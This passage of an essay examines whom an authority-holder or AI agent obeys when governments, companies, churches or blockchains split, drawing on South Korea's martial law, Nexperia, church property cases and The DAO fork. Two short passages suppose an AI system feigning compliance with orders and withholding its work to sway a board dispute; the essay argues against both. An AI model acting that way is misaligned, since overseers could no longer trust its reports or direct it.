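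Britain has written instructions for a different situation, in which a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. Each new prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, who keep them sealed in a safe on board. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the options include retaliating, not retaliating, joining an ally's forces and leaving the decision to the commander. Before opening the letter, a commander reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

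Britain's letters of last resort give a submarine commander the last wishes of a prime minister whose authority nobody disputed. They would be no help after a coup in London, when the radio might be broadcasting the plotters' announcements. Using them also depends on evidence that the government is gone, and radio silence can have other causes, so a commander needs several independent signs before acting.

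### Martial law in Seoul

Yoon Suk Yeol was South Korea's lawful president, with no rival claimant, when he declared martial law on television on the night of 3 December 2024. The military command then banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly. The constitution allows a president to declare martial law in a national emergency but requires him to lift it if a majority of the Assembly demands this. Soldiers and police blockaded the Assembly building, but lawmakers got in, and all 190 who were present voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement. His cabinet lifted it before dawn.

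Many of the troops did less than their commanders wanted. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he was ordered to bring lawmakers out of the National Assembly building, and that he told reinforcements to wait before crossing a bridge over the Han River. Hong Jang-won, a senior intelligence official, testified that he refused to help arrest a list of politicians. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police with giving the Assembly time to vote.

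An officer in Seoul could ask whether martial law ever permitted troops to stop the Assembly from voting on it, without having to judge the whole constitution. After the vote, he could check the result. Other defects were harder for soldiers on the street to see. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that Yoon bypassed proper cabinet deliberation and then falsified the official proclamation to hide this. Anyone who later examined the document would have found evidence of a procedure that had not taken place.

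Yoon's guards faced a closer version of the two-ministers problem in January 2025. The Assembly had impeached him, which suspended his powers, and investigators came to his residence with a court warrant for his arrest. The presidential security service turned them away. When the investigators returned twelve days later, most guards did not resist. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon that covered his use of the guards and his treatment of the cabinet.

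In February 2026 a court sentenced former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol to life in prison for insurrection. He appealed, prosecutors asked for the death penalty, and the Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). Courts also punished people who had carried out his plans. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon and his former defense minister to 23 years each for sending drones over North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, and the former head of military counterintelligence to ten years, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

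Hong refused openly, while other officers moved slowly. Moving slowly was safer for a soldier whose superior might have punished a refusal, and it gave the Assembly time. But it would be a poor model for the payments system, because a minister who knew that the system might pretend to comply could not trust its reports even in ordinary times. If the system refused openly, the minister and everyone else who could see the refusal would at least know which orders it had not carried out.

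## Whom an AI serves when its company is sold, fails or splits

A company exists under the law of a state, and that law normally outlasts the company. The state keeps a register of companies, its statutes determine how directors gain and lose office, and its courts stay open when a business fails. A company's staff can therefore usually find out whom to obey from a register or a court order. After a coup, however, rivals may be fighting over the courts themselves. A bankruptcy judge can also divide a company's property even if its creditors disagree, whereas Yugoslavia's successor states bargained for years over its property.

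Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to order timber and pay suppliers. The agent runs on a model that an AI developer trained and keeps on its own servers. Either company could be sold or go bankrupt, but the case is simpler when this happens to the furniture maker.

### From merger to dissolution

Until a merger takes effect, the furniture maker's directors and the managers they appoint instruct the agent, even after the merger contract is signed. The buyer can often veto unusual spending during this period, but competition law generally bars it from running the business early if the deal needs official clearance. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, the disappearing company's property, powers and debts pass to the surviving company when the merger takes effect, and the survivor's directors take charge. If the buyer purchases the furniture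 maker's shares instead, the principal does not change, because the company remains the same legal person. Its new owners exercise control by choosing its directors.

In a sale of assets, the furniture maker also survives, and the buyer gets only what the contract lists. The furniture maker's managers instruct the agent until the sale closes. If the list includes the ordering system, the buyer instructs the agent afterwards. If not, the furniture maker keeps instructing it, even if it has sold its factories and has no use for timber. The agent would have to know what is on the list, and companies often keep the list confidential.

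When a company cannot pay its debts, the directors' powers depend on the insolvency procedure. In an American reorganization under chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, the existing managers usually stay but need a judge's approval for anything outside ordinary business. If the plan succeeds, the reorganized company's directors take over. In a liquidation under chapter 7, a trustee replaces the managers and sells the property. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a trustee could also waive the confidentiality of a bankrupt company's talks with its lawyer without the old managers' consent.

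American banks have the most complete rule. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, usually takes charge of it. Under the *Federal Deposit Insurance Act*, the FDIC then succeeds "by operation of law" to all the bank's rights and powers. It also succeeds to those that shareholders, officers and directors had over the bank, which leaves nobody with a rival claim. In *Zucker v. Rodriguez*, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the FDIC had succeeded to claims that the administrator of a bank's parent company was trying to bring against the directors. Congress used the same formula in 2010 for large financial companies that are not banks, in a section titled *Powers and duties of the Corporation*. Under these rules, a bank clerk needs to know only that the FDIC's appointment is genuine and doesn't have to judge who deserves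 to run the bank.

A dissolved company continues to exist for a while for limited purposes. In Delaware it has three years to collect debts, settle lawsuits and distribute what remains, but it cannot carry on its old business. If a furniture company used an AI agent to buy timber, its directors or a court-appointed receiver could tell the agent to pay an old timber bill during those three years, but not to order more timber. After that, nobody could instruct the agent. In England, whatever a dissolved company still owned goes to the Crown, so an agent left running on a forgotten server would have an owner. But the Crown does not take over the company's business, so the agent would have no one to order timber for.

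### When an agent's authority ends

Under American agency law, an agent's authority ends when a principal that is not an individual ceases to exist, begins a process that will lead to its end, or has its powers suspended, "except as provided by law". This rule appears in section 3.07(4) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006).

Without the exception, the rule would stop the timber agent on the day its company began to dissolve. The exception keeps businesses running, because the statutes on mergers, bankruptcy and bank failures provide for someone to take over. Elsewhere, the Restatement requires agents to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal has designated. A bankrupt company does not designate its trustee, so the trustee's right to give orders has to come from the bankruptcy statute.

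The agent therefore stops by default unless the law supplies a successor. This default is reasonable for companies because the law nearly always supplies one. International law presumes the opposite about states, which continue to exist even when nobody can speak for them.

When an individual principal dies, the agent's authority ends only once the agent has notice of the death. Section 3.07(4) doesn't require notice, so an agent could lose its authority without knowing it. A separate provision ends authority when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. An AI that saw every payment bounce and every manager's account close would have reason to conclude this, even if no one had told it anything.

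Outsiders may not know that the agent's authority has ended either. Under the Restatement, an agent keeps apparent authority as long as a supplier can reasonably believe it still acts for the company. Whoever takes over may have to honor orders the agent had no right to place, and so has good reason to warn suppliers and cancel passwords quickly. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that monitoring and legal enforcement will work well on agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale. A dismissed purchasing clerk might place a few more orders before anyone noticed, but software could place thousands. The software may also have passed tasks to other AI agents, and someone would have to find and stop those too.

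### Weights, passwords and promises

If the AI developer fails, the furniture maker is still the principal for timber orders, but control of the underlying model can pass to a stranger. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run and retrain it. Credentials such as passwords and signing keys give access to the servers, and customer contracts determine what the developer owes the furniture maker. A bankruptcy trustee takes over the developer's rights in all of these. But the weights may be on a cloud company's machines, and the only person who knows the password may be an engineer who left last month. Until the trustee gets the password, she has a legal right to the model but can't control it.

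Sellers can also divide a business between buyers. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and some researchers from Windsurf, which made AI coding tools, in a deal worth about $2.4 billion that included a license to Windsurf's technology. Three days later Cognition agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including its product and brand. Company law allows two companies to each lawfully hold a copy of the same model, and each copy then serves the company that holds it.

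A change of developer can harm a customer without the customer noticing. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The developer's new owner could make such a deal with a timber merchant the day after the sale, and the furniture maker would keep using what looked like the same agent.

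Whether the developer's promises to users bind a buyer depends mainly on the form of the sale. In a merger, the surviving company takes on those promises along with the developer's other debts. A buyer of assets generally takes on only the obligations it agrees to, unless, for example, it is really the old company under a new name. In February 2025 HP agreed to pay $116 million for most of Humane's technology and staff, but it did not take over Humane's business selling the AI Pin, a wearable assistant. The pins lost their connection to Humane's servers ten days after the announcement, and only people who had bought one recently could get refunds.

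The customers of Embodied, a California company, fared no better without a buyer. Embodied sold Moxie, a robot companion for children that cost about $800 and depended on the company's servers. In December 2024 it told families that a funding round had fallen through and that the robots would soon stop working, and it did not promise refunds. Nobody disputed who controlled Moxie, but the company could not keep the robots working without money to run the servers. Later that month it offered software that would let owners run the robot from their own computers, which was probably the most useful thing it could still do for them.

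Bankruptcy law protects only some of a company's promises. A trustee may reject a continuing contract, which leaves the customer with a claim for damages that is seldom paid in full. A business that has licensed a model may choose to keep its license, but it cannot make a bankrupt developer go on running the servers. If a company promised never to sell personal data, an American court must examine any sale that would break the promise. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the nonprofit that bought it for $305 million promised to honor its privacy policy.

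Other promises can end with the company that made them. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists as a company. A buyer of its assets could decline to take on that commitment. A buyer could also retrain a model to remove a restriction that users had relied on, so a promise built into a model's behavior may not outlast a sale either.

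### A seal and a staff revolt

Succession rules do not stop people inside a company from fighting over who runs it. In June 2020 the board of Arm China, a joint venture between the British chip designer Arm and Chinese investors, voted 7 to 1 to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest. Wu contested the dismissal, kept the company's seal and remained its registered legal representative. Under Chinese practice, either the seal or the representative's signature can commit a company to a contract. Wu went on running Arm China until April 2022, when the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative.

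If an AI agent accepts any instruction that carries the right digital signature, a dismissed chief executive who keeps the signing key can still control the agent, much as Wu used the seal to keep control of Arm China. The board needs a way to replace the key without his cooperation, and the agent needs an outside record, such as a company register, to check any claim that the key has changed hands. Arm China's board had a good legal case against Wu from the start, but it could not enforce his dismissal until the register changed.

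OpenAI's dispute in November 2023 lasted five days, and it was clear throughout who held formal authority. On 17 November the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It named Mira Murati interim chief executive and two days later replaced her with Emmett Shear. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Late on 21 November the company announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

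An AI agent that followed the board would have obeyed Murati, then Shear, then Altman once he was reappointed, and would have been right each time. Authority was continuous because the old board agreed to the change. But it agreed under pressure from employees the company could not operate without. If AI systems did most of the employees' work and always followed the board, employees would lose this leverage. That would help a board whether it had good reasons to dismiss a chief executive or was abusing its power. An AI that withheld its work to influence the outcome would be a worse solution, because it would then hold the power the employees had.

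### Freezing the position

Courts can protect a company before they decide who validly runs it. Delaware has a special action for disputes over who validly holds office, and a judge can issue a status quo order while the case is pending. The order typically lets one group run daily business but forbids it from making major transactions without notifying the other side or getting the court's permission.

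Dutch judges went further with Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen that the Chinese electronics group Wingtech bought between 2018 and 2020. In early October 2025 the Enterprise Chamber, which handles company disputes at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech. Its concerns included a conflict of interest over orders to a Chinese company. The law firm AMS Advocaten's *Nexperia* explains that the judges first acted without hearing the other side, to "freeze" the situation until a hearing a few days later.

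In February 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation at Nexperia and kept its measures in place. According to the court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a temporary director serves in the company and an administrator holds all but one of the shares. Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching still owns the shares but has lost its majority of the votes while the case lasts. The remaining share lets Yuching attend shareholder meetings and see company information.

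An order like this suits an AI agent better than dormancy does because it identifies who may give instructions, so suppliers get paid while the dispute continues. But the temporary managers have to make real decisions, so a freeze isn't neutral, and it can last. Thirteen months after the first measures, the chamber confirmed that its appointed officials could ask investors about buying a stake, possibly a majority one, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The officials said they had not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership, but Wingtech called their plans expropriation.

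### Two states, two controllers

On 18 October 2025, less than two weeks after the Amsterdam ruling that confirmed Zhang's suspension, Nexperia's Chinese unit told its employees to follow its own managers. They had "the right to reject" other instructions, according to China Economic Review's *Nexperia China tells employees to ignore orders from Dutch head office*. DealStreetAsia's *Nexperia says Chinese unit operating as usual amid tensions with the Netherlands* reported that outside instructions needed the approval of the unit's Chinese legal representative, and that the unit would go on paying salaries and bonuses itself. Hobbes tied a soldier's obligation partly to who kept him fed, and by that reasoning the unit's promise to pay wages would support its claim to its employees' obedience.

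The Chinese unit had an argument, because each subsidiary in a corporate group is a separate legal person and the staff in China worked for a Chinese company. An AI agent that serves a whole group may therefore have many principals without anyone noticing. The reply to the Chinese unit is that headquarters owned the Chinese company and could normally replace its managers. In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), headquarters accused those managers of ignoring lawful instructions, taking the Chinese companies' seals and telling customers to pay into unauthorized bank accounts.

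The two sides then fought over computers. In March 2026 the Chinese unit said headquarters had disabled the office accounts of all its employees and interrupted some production, according to The Standard's *Nexperias China unit says most operations have resumed*. Nexperia (2026) replied that it had not locked any manufacturing systems and was protecting itself because the Chinese managers had moved more than 100 computers to another network and removed hard disks from laptops. If an AI agent had been working in the Chinese factories, headquarters could have closed its accounts and the local managers could have moved the machines it ran on.

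Company law might still be able to handle all this if one court could settle it. In September 2025 the Dutch government ordered a freeze on changes to Nexperia's business on national security grounds. It suspended the order that November, but the Amsterdam court's measures stayed in force. In May 2026 Wingtech sued in Dongguan, in southern China, for compensation and the return of control, relying on China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, the South China Morning Post reported. By the end of August the Dongguan court had frozen up to 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment arm (AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026) puts this at 381 million Singapore dollars). It also froze Nexperia's shares in several Chinese subsidiaries.

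On 2 November the Dongguan court issued another order, which Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling intellectual property or assets. Nine days later the Amsterdam court forbade Wingtech to use it that way and told it to withdraw two of its claims in China. One of those claims demanded all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation continued. By Wingtech's account, most breaches of the Dutch ruling carry fines of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China. It also warned that anyone who helped violate the Chinese orders could be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), a report in Chinese state media.

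A higher legal order usually determines who controls a company, but here there are two legal orders and neither is above the other. The Amsterdam measures also apply to the Chinese unit. If an AI agent there managed the group's patents, it could breach the Dongguan order by helping headquarters sell one, or the Amsterdam order by obstructing the sale. The group could run a separate agent for each subsidiary and have each follow its local courts. That would keep wages and routine business orders moving, but the agents would still receive conflicting instructions about property the whole group shares.

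Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts, effective 1 October 2025, because it had lost actual control of them. The accounts therefore reflect who controls the subsidiaries, although headquarters still claims the right to instruct them.

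## Church splits: deferring to a hierarchy or reading the documents

When a church splits, both groups usually say they are the church and the other has left it. A secular court has to award the building to one of them. Unlike the courts in Amsterdam and Dongguan, it normally has no rival claiming power over the land. But the groups have often split over religious beliefs, and in the United States the First Amendment forbids judges to decide whose beliefs are right.

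Judges have used three methods to decide who gets the property when a church splits. English courts gave it to the group that kept the founders' doctrine. American courts deferred to the church's own highest body, and since 1979 they have also been free to read deeds and charters as they would for any other owner.

### Keeping faith with the founders

English judges treated a church's property as a trust. Donors gave money for a purpose, and whoever held it later had to use it for that purpose. Lord Eldon said in 1813 that if the deed made no provision for a split, he did not think the law would take property from members for keeping to the principles on which their congregation had first united.

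The best-known result of this test came in Scotland. The founders of the Free Church of Scotland left the established church in 1843 because they objected to lay patrons choosing ministers, but they still believed the state should support a church. In 1900 most of the Free Church merged with the United Presbyterians, who opposed state support. Cranmer recounts in *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review* that the minority that had voted against the merger arrived at the assembly hall the next day and found the gates locked and two policemen on guard. The minority sued for everything the Free Church had owned.

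The minority of the Free Church of Scotland that rejected union with the United Presbyterian Church lost in the Scottish courts but won in the House of Lords in 1904, by five votes to two. Lord Halsbury, who presided, said that a court had "nothing to do with the soundness or unsoundness of a particular doctrine" and only had to find the original purpose of the trust that held the church's property. To do so, he compared what the two churches taught about state support and about predestination, the belief that God has already chosen who will be saved. He concluded that they still disagreed and had merely agreed to say nothing about it.

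The church's majority had followed its procedure for changing the rules, which required the consent of most of its regional bodies. Lord Davey replied that this procedure regulated the assembly's powers but did not add to them. Most of the judges therefore treated some founding principles as unchangeable, much as Ceylon's politicians later treated section 29. Lord Macnaghten, dissenting, asked whether the church was in that case "a dead branch and not a living Church".

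The House of Lords' ruling gave 24 Free Church ministers and their adherents 1,100 churches and property worth about £10 million, according to *Scots' Free Church* (1904), a cable in New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News. The *Churches (Scotland) Act, 1905*, through which Parliament took over the allocation of the property, records a royal commission's finding that they were "unable adequately to carry out all the trusts". By 1908 Parliament's commissioners had assigned the Free Church just over 100 churches. The Lords had identified an owner that could not administer the property, and only a legislature whose authority both sides accepted could correct the result.

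Scottish courts still hear arguments of this kind. Gau records in *Recent Ecclesiastical Cases* that the Free Church suspended 22 ministers in January 2000, and that they withdrew, called themselves the Free Church of Scotland (Continuing) and claimed all the property. Lady Paton ruled against them in 2005. The founding-doctrine test protects a minority from being outvoted, but the minority must prove that the majority abandoned something fundamental, and a judge must decide what was fundamental.

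### Following the highest church body

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Watson v. Jones* (1872) grew out of a quarrel over slavery at a Presbyterian church in Louisville, Kentucky. Two of its three ruling elders, who governed the church with the pastor, kept rehiring a minister most members did not want. The synod, a regional church body, sent a committee to call a meeting of the congregation. In January 1866 the two elders refused to open the building, so the members met on the sidewalk and elected three more elders. Kentucky's highest court ruled against the new elders. By then the synod had divided, and the General Assembly, the highest Presbyterian body, recognized the antislavery side.

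The Supreme Court ruled for the antislavery side too. Justice Samuel Miller held that when the highest body of a hierarchical church has decided a question of faith, discipline or church law, civil courts "must accept such decisions as final". He reasoned that people who join such a church consent to its government, and that their consent would mean little if anyone who lost could appeal to a secular judge. He added that secular judges would know less about the church's law than its own tribunals. Miller thought the English rule suited a country where the Lord Chancellor, who heard such cases, also helped to run an established church.

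Miller limited this deference in two ways. An independent congregation has no higher body, so its majority, or the officers its rules put in charge, would control the building. Miller also kept the founding-doctrine test where a donor had written the doctrine down. If a donor had expressly dedicated a building to people who believe in the Trinity, a court should stop even a large majority from using it to teach the opposite.

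The Serbian Orthodox case of 1976 shows how far deference can go. Church authorities in Belgrade had removed Dionisije Milivojevich, their bishop for the United States and Canada, and divided his diocese into three. The Illinois Supreme Court held that his removal was invalid because the church had not followed its own rules. The US Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that judges who check whether a church tribunal obeyed church law are deciding church law themselves. The Court left open a possible exception for fraud or collusion. Under this approach, courts accept the decision of a church's highest body even if it arguably violated the church constitution that gives it its authority.

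### Reading the deeds

Georgia's courts applied a version of the English test. They presumed that a local church held its property in trust for the denomination, unless the denomination had substantially abandoned its original doctrine. In the 1960s a jury decided that the southern Presbyterians had done so, as the Jack Miller Center's *Presbyterian Church v. Hull Church* describes. The evidence included the ordination of women, political statements and liberal theology, according to Christianity Today's *Secular Courts Must Avoid Doctrinal Disputes*. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not put such a question to a jury, and mentioned in passing that "neutral principles of law" existed for property disputes.

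Georgia's judges turned that phrase into a method. They read the deeds, the state's trust statutes, the local church's charter and the denomination's constitution, looking for language that created a trust. If they found none, whoever held legal title kept the building. The Presbyterian denomination lost because its constitution contained no such language. The United Methodist Church won a similar case because its constitution, the Book of Discipline, contained a trust clause, although the local church's deeds did not.

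In *Jones v. Wolf* (1979) the U.S. Supreme Court approved the method by five votes to four. Members of the Vineville Presbyterian Church in Macon, Georgia, had voted 164 to 94 to leave their denomination. A commission appointed by the regional presbytery then declared the 94 to be the "true congregation". Justice Harry Blackmun held that a state need not defer to such a commission if it can settle who owns the property without deciding questions of doctrine. He thought churches could easily protect themselves by adding a trust clause to their documents before a dispute arose.

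The courts still had to decide who spoke for the Vineville church. Blackmun said that Georgia could presume that the majority did, unless the church's documents provided otherwise. But if Georgia law identified a congregation by the denomination's own rules, its courts would have to accept the commission's answer. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back, and later that year Georgia's supreme court adopted the majority presumption, so the 164 members in the majority kept the building.

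Justice Lewis Powell's dissent began from the fact that the deeds named the Vineville church as owner and the parties disputed only who controlled it. Everyone in the London litigation likewise agreed that the gold belonged to Venezuela's central bank. Powell argued that neutral principles amounted to a restriction on evidence. A church's constitution is mostly written in religious language, so a judge who may consider only the language of trusts and property will miss the hierarchy its members agreed to. The judge will then impose majority rule on a church that never adopted it and so, in effect, reverse the church's decision on the religious question that caused the split.

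Blackmun replied that judges who defer must also examine a church's constitution to find out which body is highest, which can be hard. This holds for churches whose structure is unclear, but the Presbyterians' structure was clear, and Powell was right that Georgia's courts had disregarded it. Blackmun's better argument was that a denomination that knows the rule can rewrite its documents before later disputes.

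### One parish, three winners

Suppose a parish called St. Anne's has 200 members and belongs to a hierarchical denomination founded on the belief that all clergy must be men. The denomination's assembly votes to let women serve as deacons but not as priests. In the parish, 20 members reject any change, 60 accept the assembly's decision, and 120 want women as priests too and vote to take the parish into a denomination that has them. The deed names "the trustees of St. Anne's", and no document mentions a trust for the denomination.

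Under the founding-doctrine test, the 20 get the building if the judge considers an all-male clergy fundamental. A judge who defers to the hierarchy awards it to the 60, because the assembly recognizes them as the parish. A judge who applies neutral principles and presumes majority rule awards it to the 120. If the assembly had added a trust clause to its constitution a year earlier, the 60 would probably win under neutral principles too, even if everyone's beliefs and votes were the same.

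### Episcopalians and their trust clause

The Episcopal Church took Blackmun's advice within months. In September 1979 it adopted a rule, the Dennis Canon, declaring that every parish holds its property in trust for the denomination. Whether that rule works has depended on state law.

The Diocese of Fort Worth, in Texas, voted to leave the Episcopal Church in 2008, and a minority stayed. In 2020 the Texas Supreme Court ruled unanimously for those who had left. It held that the diocese's own documents determined who controlled the diocese, and that the Dennis Canon did not create an irrevocable trust under Texas law. The diocese had rejected the trust years before it left.

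Most of the Diocese of South Carolina left the Episcopal Church in 2012. The state supreme court issued five opinions in 2017, and lawyers could not agree on what it had decided. In 2022 the justices examined each parish's documents. Parishes that had accepted the denomination's rules in strong enough terms lost their buildings, and the others kept theirs. The outcome depended on wording chosen by earlier church officers, even though the parishes had left together and for the same reasons.

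### Methodists who bought their way out

The United Methodist Church had a stronger trust clause, but in 2019 a special General Conference added Paragraph 2553 to the Book of Discipline, which let a congregation leave with its property over disagreements about homosexuality. Two-thirds of the members voting and the regional conference had to approve. The congregation also had to pay about two years' contributions to the denomination and its share of future pension costs. By the time the provision expired at the end of 2023, more than 7,600 congregations had left, roughly a quarter of the denomination's churches in the United States.

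For these congregations, no judge had to decide which group was the true church. The denomination gave up its claim for a price, by mutual agreement. This depended on a top body willing to sell and congregations able to pay. Some congregations say they never got a fair chance. In West Virginia, 33 churches filed a lawsuit accusing conference leaders of misleading them about whether they qualified. A court dismissed it and the churches appealed, according to *West Virginia Methodist Lawsuit Dismissed, Appealed* (Stewart, 2026), an article on a conservative advocacy group's website.

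Judges have generally refused to decide whether a congregation left properly. UM News' *High court orders church-exit suits be dismissed* reports that Oklahoma's highest court ordered the dismissal of lawsuits over Paragraph 2553 because deciding them would have meant interpreting church rules. A Texas appeals court did the same in October 2025 in a conference's suit against more than 30 congregations for leaving without following the paragraph's procedure (ReligiousLiberty.TV, 2026). That refusal helped the congregations, which were still in their buildings.

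In Florida, respect for church autonomy had the opposite effect. According to the legal blog Religion Clause (2026), an appeals court deferred in April 2026 to a decision by the Methodists' highest tribunal that congregations must make large payments if they want to leave with their property. Deferring to a tribunal favors whoever controls it, while declining to decide favors whoever occupies the building, much as courts that declined to choose a government favored the one in office.

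Courts have been more willing to rule when the dispute is about ownership. In November 2025 Tennessee judges enforced the Methodist trust clause against Bethel, a congregation that said it had never intended to give its property away (Religion Clause, 2025). In March 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court voted five to two to order trial judges to hear a conference's property claims in 15 cases. Justice Sellers thought that citing the trust clause did not turn a property dispute into a religious one (Religion Clause, *Alabama Supreme Court Orders Trial Courts to Hear Claims of United Methodist*, 2026). Justice Mendheim, dissenting, thought it impossible to read the Book of Discipline "in purely secular terms" and wanted courts that took such cases to ignore it. Ignoring it would remove the denomination's best evidence wherever a deed named only the local church.

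The method has also spread to disputes that are not about church buildings. In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court let a regional Methodist body sue Southern Methodist University, which had rewritten its governing documents to cut its ties to the church, but the court did not decide who was right, according to The Texas Tribune's *United Methodist Church can fight to prevent split with SMU* (2025). In July 2026 the *Singh Cert Petition* (2026) asked the US Supreme Court whether judges may use neutral principles to decide who belongs to a Nevada Sikh society and who manages it, when the society's documents define both in religious terms.

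### Capturing the top or drafting the papers

Deferring to a church's highest body is easy when everyone can see which body that is, but a faction that takes over that body also gains control of every church building under it. New York's legislature feared this during the Cold War. It believed the Soviet government was using the Moscow patriarch's church, so it passed a law that moved control of the Russian Orthodox cathedral in Manhattan from the patriarch to a church based in America. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in 1952 because the legislature had overruled a church's choice of its own leaders. A payments system told to follow its country's highest court would be vulnerable to the same kind of takeover, as the dispute over Venezuela's judges showed.

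Under neutral principles, a faction gains less by taking control of a church's hierarchy, because the documents may protect local members from those in charge. But the method favors whoever wrote those documents. A denomination's lawyers can put a trust clause in a national rulebook, and a congregation that paid for its own building may find decades later that its membership bound it to that clause. The method also needs documents that cover the question. Vineville's deeds identified the owner but not who spoke for the owner, so Georgia's judges used state law to decide that. A company charter that requires an AI agent to serve "the company" has the same gap if two boards each claim to be the company's legitimate board.

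Drafters can fill that gap in advance by naming the body that decides after a split. But if a majority can repeal the clause, it can do so before leaving, just as the Fort Worth diocese repudiated its trust before it left, and the minority then loses its protection. Making the clause permanent prevents this but binds later members to a choice by the founders that they no longer share, which was Lord Macnaghten's objection in 1904.

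## Blockchain forks: when both sides keep a copy

The Vineville congregation had one building, so a Georgia court had to give it to one group or the other. When the users of a blockchain split, each side can keep the whole ledger, including everyone's balances, so no court has to decide who gets it.

A blockchain is a ledger that thousands of computers, called nodes, each store in full. Transactions are added in batches called blocks. Each block includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old entry has to rebuild every later block too. No bank or registrar runs the ledger. On Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, operators called miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes enormous computing power, and the winner earns new coins. This system is called proof of work. Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, switched in 2022 to proof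 of stake, in which people lock up coins as a deposit, take turns adding blocks and can lose the deposit if they cheat.

### How a node picks a history

When a node receives two versions of recent history, it first discards any block that breaks its rules, such as one that spends the same coin twice. It then follows the valid chain with the most work or stake behind it. The Ethereum Foundation (2014) described this as scoring each chain and treating the highest-scoring one as the truth for the time being.

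This procedure settles accidental splits quickly. Suppose miners in Iceland and Texas each find a valid block within the same second. Some nodes receive the Icelandic block first and others the Texan one. If the next miner to find a block builds on the Icelandic one, that chain has more work behind it, and the nodes that had followed the Texan block switch to it. Miners have a reason to converge on one chain, because they earn nothing for work on the losing one.

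A hard fork is a change that makes the new blocks invalid under the old rules. If half the nodes accept blocks of up to eight megabytes and the other half accept only one, the second group will discard a large block before comparing the work behind each chain. Those nodes would ignore the rival chain even if it had ten times as much computing power behind it. Each side's rules make its own chain the only valid one, much as the Articles of Confederation and the new constitution led to opposite conclusions about New Hampshire's vote. *Analyzing User Migration in Blockchain Online Social Networks* (Ba, Dileo and colleagues, 2024) explains that a soft fork stays compatible with the old rules, so everyone can remain on one chain.

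Bitcoin had an accidental hard fork in March 2013, when a new version of the software accepted a block that the old version rejected. *Hard Forks* (2016), a post on the investor's blog AVC, recalls that people dealt with it quickly. The software could not have settled the split, but nobody wanted two Bitcoins. Developers asked miners to go back to the old version, and the miners did so within hours, abandoning the chain with more work behind it.

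### The theft from The DAO

In 2016 a large group of Ethereum users did disagree. Ethereum's ledger runs programs, called smart contracts, that can hold and pay out its currency, ether. One of these was The DAO, an investment fund launched on 30 April 2016 whose members would vote on what to finance. It raised about $150 million, according to *The DAO Hack* (Cryptonomy, 2018).

The program had a flaw. When a member withdrew money, the program sent the ether before reducing the member's balance, so another program could trigger the same payment repeatedly. On 17 June someone used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. The fund's rules kept the thief from spending the money for several weeks. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move much of the remaining ether to safety.

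Ethereum's developers proposed to edit the ledger. At a chosen block, the software would move all the ether in The DAO and its offshoots into a new contract, from which investors could collect one ether for every 100 of their DAO tokens. Under the existing rules, ether could leave an account only if the owner's key signed the transfer or the account's own program made it, and this transfer would have neither authorization. The plan was therefore a break in authority, even though its purpose was to return stolen money.

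In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Foundation that no single entity could make this decision. Instead, an online poll, in which each ether counted as one vote, would set the default in Geth, the Foundation's Ethereum software. Holders of about 87 percent of the ether in the poll favored the fork, according to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*. But turnout was only 4.5 percent, as Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin later noted in *Proof of Stake*, so these supporters held about 4 percent of all ether.

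The fork took place on 20 July 2016, at block 1,920,000, and moved about 12 million ether. Buterin (2016) reported that day in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85 percent of miners had followed it. Anyone who objected could run the same software with an option that kept the old chain. The poll was not binding, but it determined the default for people who installed the update without choosing.

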